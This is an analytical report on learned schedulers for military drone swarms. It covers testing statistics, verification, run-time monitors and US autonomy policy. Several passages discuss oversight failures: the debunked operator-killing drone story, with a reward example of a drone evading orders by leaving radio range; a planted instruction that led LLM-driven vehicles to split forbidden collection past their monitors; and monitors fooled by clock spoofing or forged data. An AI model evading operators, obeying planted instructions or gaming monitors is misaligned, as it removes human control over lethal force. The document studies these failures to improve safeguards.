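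By contrast, the cars left their lanes slightly less on the real track than in the simple simulator, because an extra controller smoothed their movements. An evaluator who had measured only lane keeping would have concluded that the policies transferred well. Results for cars may not carry over to aircraft, but public accounts of how the X-62A differed from simulation lack this kind of side-by-side measurement.

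### Passing one test is weak evidence about another

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on 18 simulated tasks, six of them with groups of quadcopters. They applied 13 kinds of disturbance, which distorted what agents observed, changed what they did or altered their surroundings. Some were random, and others came from programs that searched for the most harmful disturbances. They measured performance during each disturbance and, separately, recovery after it.

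Teams that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to do best under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Good performance with distorted actions was a poor guide to performance with distorted observations. A team that withstood a small disturbance to every agent could fail when a single agent suffered a large one. The paper concludes that robustness does not carry over between kinds of disturbance, though its statistics support the slightly weaker claim that correlations between kinds are much lower than those within a kind. Even so, a swarm that has passed a jamming test needs a separate test with one faulty sensor.

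Training settings that are rarely listed in sales brochures also affect performance. Li and colleagues adjusted only these settings and improved normal performance by 53% on average and performance under disturbance by 35%. But they chose the best settings for each task using the same measures they used to calculate the gains, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a multi-agent method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents or random seed (the number that starts the random choices in training). Lamenza and colleagues trained each version of their policy only once, so small differences between versions may be chance. Surveys can't fully correct for this. Ekechi and colleagues rated the scalability of published drone methods as high, moderate or low, but based the ratings partly on claims by the methods' own developers.

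### Training across varied conditions

The usual remedy is to vary the training conditions, as the Have Remy engineers did with domain randomisation. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), one policy trained on many racetracks flew unseen tracks in simulation and on a real drone, without further training for each track. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) trained teams whose members sometimes malfunctioned, which improved final performance by up to 45% in a foraging game and 21% in a chase game.

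Designers can also combine a learned policy with a fixed rule. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a control barrier function, a formula that defines which movements keep the drones within safe limits. Three real drones carried a load to its goal in all ten test scenarios. The policy was trained on teams of three to five drones and also worked with six. The evidence for larger teams is more limited, since it covers only two scenarios, and the researchers removed some obstacles from the harder one to make room.

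Varying the conditions in training mainly makes a policy robust to changes in those same conditions. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two policies for a single drone as the simulated aircraft became heavier and its thrust rose in proportion. MAVRL, an older policy trained in more cluttered surroundings, did as well or better among dense obstacles at first, but its success rate fell quickly as the weight increased. The newer policy maintained its success rate and did better in 26 of 35 tests.

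Policies trained on team games have the same limit. *MARL-GPT* (2026) describes a general model that adapted to new team sizes if training had included similar ones, but struggled with a type of unit missing from its training data. In *TABX* (2026), every method that varied the training scenarios won fewer than half its games on average when the units had unfamiliar characteristics. Adding a new type of aircraft to a military swarm would be a comparable change, so earlier test results would not cover the changed swarm.

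### Written rules and human crews fail too

A fair test compares a learned policy with whatever would be used instead. In a simulated forest that the followers had not trained in, Choi and colleagues' policy succeeded in 72% of flights, down from 97% among the training pillars, which had 5-metre gaps. Three hand-written methods succeeded in 31%, 22% and 5% of flights in the forest. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy, because it had practised among obstacles while the researchers tuned the hand-written methods in open space. However, the success rates of all three hand-written methods also fell by more than half between the pillars and the forest.

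Learned policies and hand-written planners both have trouble with larger teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tested a policy trained with four robots on larger teams. The policy succeeded less often as the number of robots grew, but in one layout a standard planner was unreliable with five robots and failed completely with eight. In another layout, a stronger planner failed completely with more than 13 robots.

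People also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. The OFFSET commander, for example, launched drones into a strong wind without position data. A standard of never failing in unfamiliar conditions would therefore rule out every alternative to learned policies too.

However, some of these failures are harder to notice than others. When a search program finds no plan in time, it returns none, so the operator knows there is a problem. A network returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training, so its failures may go unnoticed without a separate monitor. Most of the tests above measured steering and spacing, where failure often means a visible collision. A bad schedule can be much harder to spot, because two drones that fly to the same site look normal in flight.

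Errors can also occur in many aircraft at once, because drones with the same network and similar observations tend to make the same mistake. Human pilots who misjudge a situation often do so in different ways. Li and colleagues found that sharing one network among agents reduced performance under disturbance on average, although they still recommend it for identical agents.

### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

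Varied training makes a policy better at earning its reward, which doesn't help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. A 2023 story about an event that never happened made this problem famous. At a London summit that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to destroy air-defence sites. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack. According to The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), Hamilton said the drone "got its points by killing that threat" and therefore killed the operator. In a version that spread on social media, the Air Force then trained the drone not to attack people, and it attacked communication towers instead.

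The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the summit, published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson who said the service had run no such simulation. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* also reports Hamilton's statement that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". The story is therefore not evidence about any actual policy.

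Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and whether it is depends on the reward. Suppose a survey drone earns 10 points for each site it photographs, and the operator forbids three of ten sites. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that ignores the operator earns 100. If the drone loses 20 points for each forbidden photograph, ignoring the operator earns only 40, so obeying is better. But a drone that flies out of radio range before the order arrives still earns 100, because the penalty applies only to bans it has received. The penalty discourages the drone from disobeying orders but not from avoiding them, much as the drone in the story switched from attacking the operator to attacking the towers.

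Losing contact with the operator can raise a drone's score if the operator can only veto its actions, but lowers it if the operator must approve them. A drone that earns points only for approved photographs, for example, earns nothing once it flies out of range. In the society's original account, which Willison (2023) quotes, a human gave the final "go/no go". If the drone needed a "go" to attack, killing the operator would have stopped it from earning points. The story makes sense only if the drone could attack without approval, which would put the operator on the loop rather than in it.

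Even when an operator must approve sites, a policy could learn to present them in whatever way gets them approved. A policy can learn to evade an operator only if its simulator includes an operator or a radio link that its actions can affect. The learned schedulers in the simulation studies had no operator to evade, but researchers could add one who refuses some tasks and check whether the drones start to lose contact more often when a refusal is likely.

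## Proof, testing and run-time limits

Stress tests show how a policy can fail. Before an army fields a learned scheduler, it also needs to know how often it will fail and what will limit the damage. Engineers can run many trials, prove properties of the network mathematically, or add a simple monitor that blocks forbidden actions in flight.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a scheduler fails in a fraction *p* of its missions, and that the missions are independent of one another. The chance that it completes *n* missions in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the scheduler has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 missions, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the true rate is any lower. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need so many clean missions that a scheduler with exactly that rate would complete them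 at most 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To show with 95% confidence that a swarm fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions, testers need about 30,000 missions without a failure. For any small rate, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate. At 20 minutes per mission, 30,000 missions would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of flying day and night. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 missions.

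Published trials are far smaller. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of safeguards for military drones, repeated most of its scenarios 20 times. By its slightly stricter method, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. Flying more drones at once does not help much, because eight drones on one flight share the weather, the mission and each other's decisions, so they do not count as eight trials of a scheduler.

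A simulator may be able to run 30,000 missions overnight, but the result puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator. The real failure rate can be far higher, as it was for Beerwerth and colleagues' model cars.

The trials must also resemble real missions. Suppose a scheduler fails in 1% of missions with heavy jamming and never fails otherwise. If 1% of test missions include heavy jamming, the failure rate in testing is 1 in 10,000. If an enemy heavily jams half of all real missions, the same software fails in 1 in 200. US policy on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing, but an enemy who discovers that jamming works will use more of it, and the tests will no longer be realistic.

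Retraining changes the software, so the old trials are evidence about the new network only as far as the two networks behave alike. If a comparison shows that they make different decisions in at most 1 mission in 1,000, the new network's failure rate is at most the old limit plus 1 in 1,000, a total of 11 times the old limit.

Repeating the test after each failure also makes a pass less reliable as evidence. A scheduler that fails on average once in 10,000 missions has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-mission test by luck. If its developers retrain it after every failed test without improving it, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 51%.

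### Proving something about one network

A proof can cover every case within stated limits, including cases that nobody thought to test. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes how this works for a single decision. An engineer specifies a range of observations and a response that the policy must never give. A program then tries to prove that no observation in the range produces that response, or to find one that does.

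A tiny network might decide whether a drone turns or flies on from the measured distance *x* to an obstacle. One unit computes *a* = max(0, 10 − *x*) and another *b* = max(0, 5 − *x*). The drone turns if *a* − 4.5*b* is positive. The obstacle is 5 metres away and the sensor can be wrong by up to a metre, so *x* lies between 4 and 6. Over that range, *a* lies between 4 and 6, and *b* between 0 and 1. The lowest *a* and the highest *b* give 4 − 4.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the program cannot yet prove that the drone turns.

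But those worst values never occur together, because *a* is 4 only when *x* is 6, and *b* is 1 only when *x* is 4. The program therefore splits the range in half. Between 4 and 5 metres, *a* is at least 5 and *b* is at most 1, so the result is at least 0.5. Between 5 and 6 metres, *a* is at least 4 and *b* is 0, so the result is at least 4. So the drone turns at every distance in the range. Testing alone could not establish this, because the range contains infinitely many distances.

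The computation needed grows with the size of the network because each of these units is either on or off, and the network follows a different formula for each combination. Two units have up to four combinations, and 50 have up to about 10¹⁵. Programs can rule out many combinations without examining them, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison in which a program took an hour and three quarters to map exactly where a collision-avoidance network would choose a forbidden action. An approximate method mapped 91% of that region in 13 seconds.

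A scheduler might, for example, be forbidden to send drone C to site 3, but a mask can rule that out with less effort than a proof. Proof is more useful for properties that a mask cannot enforce, such as that a one-metre error in a reported position never changes which drone gets a task.

Safety over a whole mission is harder to prove. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors add up. The proof therefore needs a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and must track the range of possible positions from step to step. To keep the calculation manageable, the program encloses this range in a simple shape that is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If each step adds 10%, a computed range 1 metre wide grows to 117 metres after 50 steps. The program then cannot rule out a collision, even if none is possible.

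Policies with memory are harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) applied an exact verification method to policies that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. The method took under four minutes for a 4-by-4 grid and a network with 4 memory units, and over 17 minutes for an 8-by-8 grid and 8 units. With a 16-by-16 grid and 12 units, it did not finish within the 45-minute limit.

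The paper's method samples memory states that could arise and estimates how often the policy would choose badly. It took about 0.02 seconds on the largest grid and found bad choices in 0.8% of the sampled states, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. On the 8-by-8 grid, the share of bad choices was about 13%, although the policy had performed well in training.

This kind of sampling needs a very large number of samples to support a claim such as "below 1 in 10,000". By the formula that Marzari and Marchesini use, measuring a rate to within 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 184 million samples. The other calculation needs only 30,000 trials because it applies only when none of them fails, while this formula has to work for any failure rate.

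### Proofs about a team

Each added drone multiplies the number of possible situations. One drone on a 20-by-20 grid has 400 possible positions. Three drones have 64 million possible combinations of positions, and seven have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses two shortcuts to avoid most of this growth. Its simulated drones exchange messages and must reach three fixed targets on such a grid without colliding. The first shortcut replaces each drone's neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that ends in an action. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. The second analyses two drones at a time and models the others by how they typically behaved in sample runs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances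 for each pair.

The analysis took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. For five drones, it gave a 0.3% chance of a collision during a mission, below the chosen limit of 1%. Ten drones form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 0.03% chance of colliding, these chances would add up to 1.35%, so the analysis could not confirm that the swarm met the limit, even if it did.

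These results apply to the trees, but the networks would fly the drones. Farooq and Iqbal prove a rule for transferring the results to the networks, but it multiplies the 2.1% disagreement by the 200 steps of a mission. The resulting upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 420%, which is uninformative. To connect the trees to the networks, they rely on 10,000 simulated missions flown by the original networks, in which the collision rate was 0.2%, so the guarantee rests partly on ordinary testing.

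The model of the other drones is also an estimate. By the paper's calculation, errors from this source could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, so its claim that the total would still be well below 1% cannot be correct. The analysis assumes that the drones start at random places across the grid. Drones launched from one truck start close together, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for that case.

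Marzari and colleagues discuss a simpler approach that checks each agent separately and treats the team as safe if every agent is safe. They leave open when this is sufficient. Two drones can each choose a permitted site and still choose the same one, so a scheduler could pass the check for every drone but fail for the team.

### Checking each action in flight

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified and recommends limiting what the learned part can do while it runs, an approach called run-time assurance. The usual design, Simplex, combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that can keep the vehicle safe, and a monitor that chooses between them (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In the X-62A dogfights, the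 safety pilots did the monitor's job.

Suppose a survey drone flies at 10 metres a second and needs 20 metres to stop. Every second, its policy proposes a new speed and heading. A monitor could handle each proposal like this:

1. The monitor intercepts the command before it reaches the autopilot.
2. It calculates where the drone would be one second later and how much room it would then need to stop, with an allowance for GPS error.
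3. It checks the area. If the boundary is 25 metres ahead, another second at full speed leaves 15 metres, which is too little to stop in. The command fails, although the drone would still be inside the area.
4. It applies the same test to the minimum and maximum altitude.
5. It checks separation by comparing the drone's possible positions with those that other drones have broadcast.
6. It checks the time. If the drone must be back by 18:00 and the flight home takes six minutes, any command to fly further out fails from 17:54.
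7. If the command passes every check, the monitor forwards it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, such as braking and hovering or flying home, and records which limit applied.
8. It returns control to the policy once there is enough margin again.

The monitor has to act while a safe action is still available, so it checks the stopping distance as well as the next position.

The software in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* blends the pilot's commands with those for a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, because a sudden switch can ruin the manoeuvre being flown. It keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre. As the safety margin shrinks, the software gives the pilot's command less weight and the backup more, until the backup takes over completely.

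When the monitor blocks an action, it must also report this to the scheduler so that the scheduler can reassign the task. Otherwise, if the monitor stops drone C at the edge of the forbidden area, the scheduler may still count C as on its way to site 3, and the site goes unphotographed.

### Separation depends on the radio

A drone can measure its own altitude, but to keep its distance from other drones it also needs to know where they are going. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a separation check outdoors on eight quadcopters. Every half second, each drone calculated and broadcast a box containing every place it could be in the next four seconds. A drone braked and hovered if its box overlapped another drone's.

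The researchers then ordered the drones to fly to the same point. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. A miss rate of up to 2.1% would still be possible even if the 140 trials were independent, and collisions on the same flight are not.

The radio was the weak point, because the drones received only about 60% of the messages and some took more than two seconds to arrive. The onboard computer, by contrast, was fast enough to check nearly 4,000 drones. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages in a row, the chance that at least one arrives is 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). Reducing the chance that none arrives to 1 in 10,000 would take 11 messages. At two a second, these span five seconds, longer than the four-second look-ahead.

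Phillips and colleagues examined 330 papers on new methods for controlling or verifying swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment. Only 1% tested swarms of more than three drones.

### When every vehicle complies and the group does not

Some limits apply to the whole group, so a monitor on one aircraft cannot check them. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones and a ground vehicle on an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) mission. A large language model (LLM) on each vehicle turned the commander's orders into tasks. The orders barred the vehicles from compiling a complete profile of a protected site without approval.

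The researchers planted an instruction in the mission data for the vehicles to divide up the collection, and the language models followed it. One vehicle recorded coordinates, another took pictures, and the other two covered communications and access routes. Each task was permitted on its own, so no vehicle's monitor reported a violation.

A mission-level monitor combined the four records and detected the complete profile. It also detected two other violations that the vehicles' own monitors had missed. Each vehicle had transmitted 300 bytes, below its own limit of 500, but the total of 1,200 exceeded the group's limit of 900. One drone had entered a sensitive zone without permission. The monitor correctly identified the vehicles responsible for each violation.

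A learned scheduler could cause the same kind of problem without a planted note. Suppose training penalises any drone that spends more than two minutes over a village. Ten drones taking turns can stay there for 20 minutes without a penalty, and if time over the village earns points, training will favour taking turns.

The mission-level monitor needs reports from every vehicle. When the researchers deleted a message in one test and silenced a vehicle in another, a simpler central monitor gave three false all-clears because it treated missing evidence as evidence that nothing had happened. The improved design numbers its messages to reveal gaps and uses its own clock to detect when a vehicle goes silent. When evidence is missing, it reports "unknown" instead of "no violation". Across four kinds of group limit, the simpler monitor gave nine false all-clears and the improved one gave none.

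The designers still have to choose how long a vehicle may be silent before the monitor reacts. With a five-second limit, the monitor detected jamming after about four seconds but raised a false alarm in roughly half of missions. With a ten-second limit, it raised no false alarms but took about nine seconds to detect the jamming.

Kekatos and colleagues warn that their perfect scores come from controlled experiments and do not measure accuracy in real operations. The monitor detects only the combinations someone has written down, and vehicles that spread the collection over several missions would escape detection. It also relies on the vehicles to report their actions truthfully, except in one test where an independent radio sensor exposed false reports.

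### A veto that the software cannot ignore

A monitor's veto is useless if faulty or hacked software can ignore it. The Guarded Swarms design therefore puts the last safeguard outside the software, in analog circuits on each vehicle that can block a command before it reaches the motors. Borghoff and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle responding to an intruding drone on a coast. A separate program stood in for the circuits and checked distance to obstacles, tilt, battery level and altitude.

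In one test, compromised control software flew a drone towards a building. When the same software was responsible for obeying the monitor's veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs, at about 5 metres a second. When a separate gate forwarded only approved commands to the autopilot, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten runs. The monitor and its limits were the same in both cases, so the different results came from where the veto was enforced.

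The simulation also revealed weaknesses in the monitor, which used a clock to judge how old its sensor readings were. With the clock held at zero, the monitor vetoed every command and grounded a healthy drone. It kept accepting readings from sensors that had stopped working when the clock was frozen at a plausible time. An attacker who controls the clock could therefore disable either the drone or part of its protection.

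In an early version, the two drones collided because the task-assignment software treated each renewal of the same mission as a new one and sent both drones after one target. A monitor can enforce separation only in the directions its sensors cover. Each drone's only distance sensor pointed straight ahead, and the drones approached each other from other directions, so the monitor did not prevent the collision.

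All the programs ran on one computer, so the study supports the logic of a separate safeguard but cannot show that real circuits would survive an attack. Ten runs without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 28%.

### What a monitor can and cannot check

Guarded Swarms also requires a human authorisation for each mission, tied to one threat and valid for 15 seconds. In 20 runs in which a scripted supervisor refused, the software never launched a mission. The researchers then fed it forged sensor data about an aircraft that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat every time and launched a mission in all ten runs in which the supervisor approved. It correctly checked for an authorisation but had no way to check whether the authorisation was justified.

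| Limit | What a monitor can compare | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Area and altitude | The drone's position and a stored map | Where the boundaries should be |
| Separation | The possible positions of two drones | How much distance is enough |
| Time | A clock and a deadline | How long an order should remain valid |
| Permission | The proposed action and a record of approval | Whether the approval was justified |
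| Lawful target | No measurement settles this | The whole judgement |
| Proportionality | No measurement settles this | The whole judgement |

The first four limits work because a person has already turned a judgement into a number, a line on a map or a record. But whether an object is a lawful target can depend on facts that the drone's sensors cannot detect. A truck may carry ammunition in the morning and wounded people in the afternoon, and look the same from above. A monitor with the same inputs must produce the same output, even though the correct output has changed. A person who sees only the drone's images would do no better, so the decision needs someone who has the missing information.

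Recognition software can label a truck "military vehicle" with 95% confidence, and a monitor can check that this confidence is above a threshold. Passing the check does not show that the label is right. Labels can be wrong, as with the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial.

The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Software can help by counting the people it detects or estimating how far an explosion would reach. But lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on a plan that may change during the flight. A designer could assign weights to both, as in a reward function, but the monitor would then apply the designer's judgement to a situation the designer had never seen.

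Designers can still use checkable limits to exclude whole groups of risky cases. A rule against any attack inside a city needs only a map and a reliable position, and would have ruled out the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The rule would also block some lawful attacks, and outside the city someone would still have to judge each target.

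## National rules on human judgement

National rules determine who must be able to judge each target and at what point. The United States has published unusually detailed rules in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### Who selects the target

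The directive classifies weapons by who selects their targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If the operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it is still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a particular model of tank.

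Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous therefore depends on who chooses the object (layer 3). In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer the final approach. A learned scheduler (layer 4) does not make a swarm autonomous as long as a person has picked the targets. The definitions treat trained networks and hand-written rules alike.

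The table applies the definitions to several ways of using a swarm. The last column shows whether the weapon needs the senior review, which requires approval from three top officials.

| What the person does | What the software does | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects five vehicles | Matches drones with vehicles, times the attacks and steers | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects one particular convoy | Divides its vehicles among the drones | Semi-autonomous | No |
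| Approves each proposed target | Searches an area and proposes targets | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Picks an area and a type of vehicle | Finds and attacks vehicles of that type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Picks an area and watches with a veto | Finds and attacks vehicles there | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Supervises the defence of a staffed base | Picks which attacking drones to intercept | Operator-supervised autonomous | No (exempt) |
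| Sends unarmed drones to photograph an area | Divides the area among them | Outside the directive | No |

Under the American definitions, Auterion's five-drone attack in Maryland would be semi-autonomous. The Swedish ALMA drone would be autonomous, because its crew specified a type of vehicle and the software chose the individual vehicle.

A scheduler can still affect who gets hurt in a semi-autonomous attack. For example, if an operator selects eight vehicles at 10:00 and sends five drones, the scheduler decides which five vehicles to attack and when. A vehicle left until 10:40 may have picked up wounded people since the operator selected it. The swarm still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected all eight vehicles. The directive limits the delay only through a general requirement that weapons finish their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's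 intentions.

If the scheduler can also send a spare drone to a vehicle it discovers on the way, the software is selecting targets and the swarm becomes autonomous. An action mask that excludes every object not on the operator's list would keep it semi-autonomous. A single software setting can therefore change the swarm's class. The directive partly accounts for this by requiring the senior review for a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. It also bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon, without approval, in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

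### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the Pentagon's directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

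A commander can exercise judgement before launch by studying an area, concluding that it contains only enemy vehicles and setting a 20-minute limit, even if software then picks each vehicle to attack. Under the directive, the officials who approve the weapon decide whether that is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewritten directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about autonomous weapons.

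The requirements for the operator's display are more concrete. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive sets no limit on the number of drones per operator and no minimum time per decision, so a display could meet all of these requirements even if requests arrived faster than anyone could judge them.

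### Testing duties

Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", a sensible requirement for swarms. It would apply to problems like the one Choi and colleagues found, where a flock of drones grew too wide for the gaps it had to fly through.

For software that uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, and relevant staff must understand the technology and be able to audit its data and design. A learned scheduler is hard to understand and audit because engineers can record a network's choices but not the reasons for them.

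Changes after the main operational tests, such as retraining a scheduler, require new tests. An approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version rather than the latest one, many small updates can together require a new review. This works only if someone tracks the total change.

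The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Testers cannot tell from the directive whether they need 30 test missions without a failure or 30,000.

### The senior review and its exemptions

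Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval twice, before formal development and again before the forces can use them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, there must also be a system for monitoring changes in how and where the forces use the weapon.

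Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or deployed unmanned vehicles, as long as they select only objects, not people, as targets. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming, are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but the separate testing duties still apply. Under a law passed in late 2025, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

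A swarm can fly in early trials before any senior review, because formal development normally begins after a preliminary design review and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Taking part in a trial such as Swarm Forge therefore does not show that senior officials have approved a weapon.

Outsiders cannot check how well the review works. Before the 2023 rewrite, a Pentagon official confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the rewrite, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon still says little about the subject, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

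In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI weapon or tool. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a non-binding memo, but Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of weapons. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

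### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting without announcing it. Joint targeting is the set of procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

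For a swarm, this would be a move from approval to veto, so actions could go ahead that nobody had examined.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It does not authorise any weapon, so an autonomous swarm would still need the approvals in Directive 3000.09.

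### The June memorandum and the missing update

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster AI adoption, with fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

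The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A system whose operator can veto attacks could meet that definition without anyone having to approve an attack in advance.

Agencies must also ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the forces depend on. This reduces suppliers' power to impose their own limits. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions.

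The 90 days ended on 3 September, but in early December 2026 the January 2023 directive was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members might know of an update before the public does.

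Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the short deadline. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in host countries. He raised the possibility that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that allies would withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. The 2023 directive requires testing against enemy interference, but to cover this scenario testers would have to consider an opponent who wants the weapon to fire.

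A defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would write the review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require means of intervention, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A learned scheduler's logic would be hard to record, and manual control would mean little for a swarm of 50 drones. Liang describes the House version as less detailed and more deferential to the Pentagon, and considers the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

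### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots in all the services. He described a model in which operators and companies adapt weapons together in short cycles (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is still preparing the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027.

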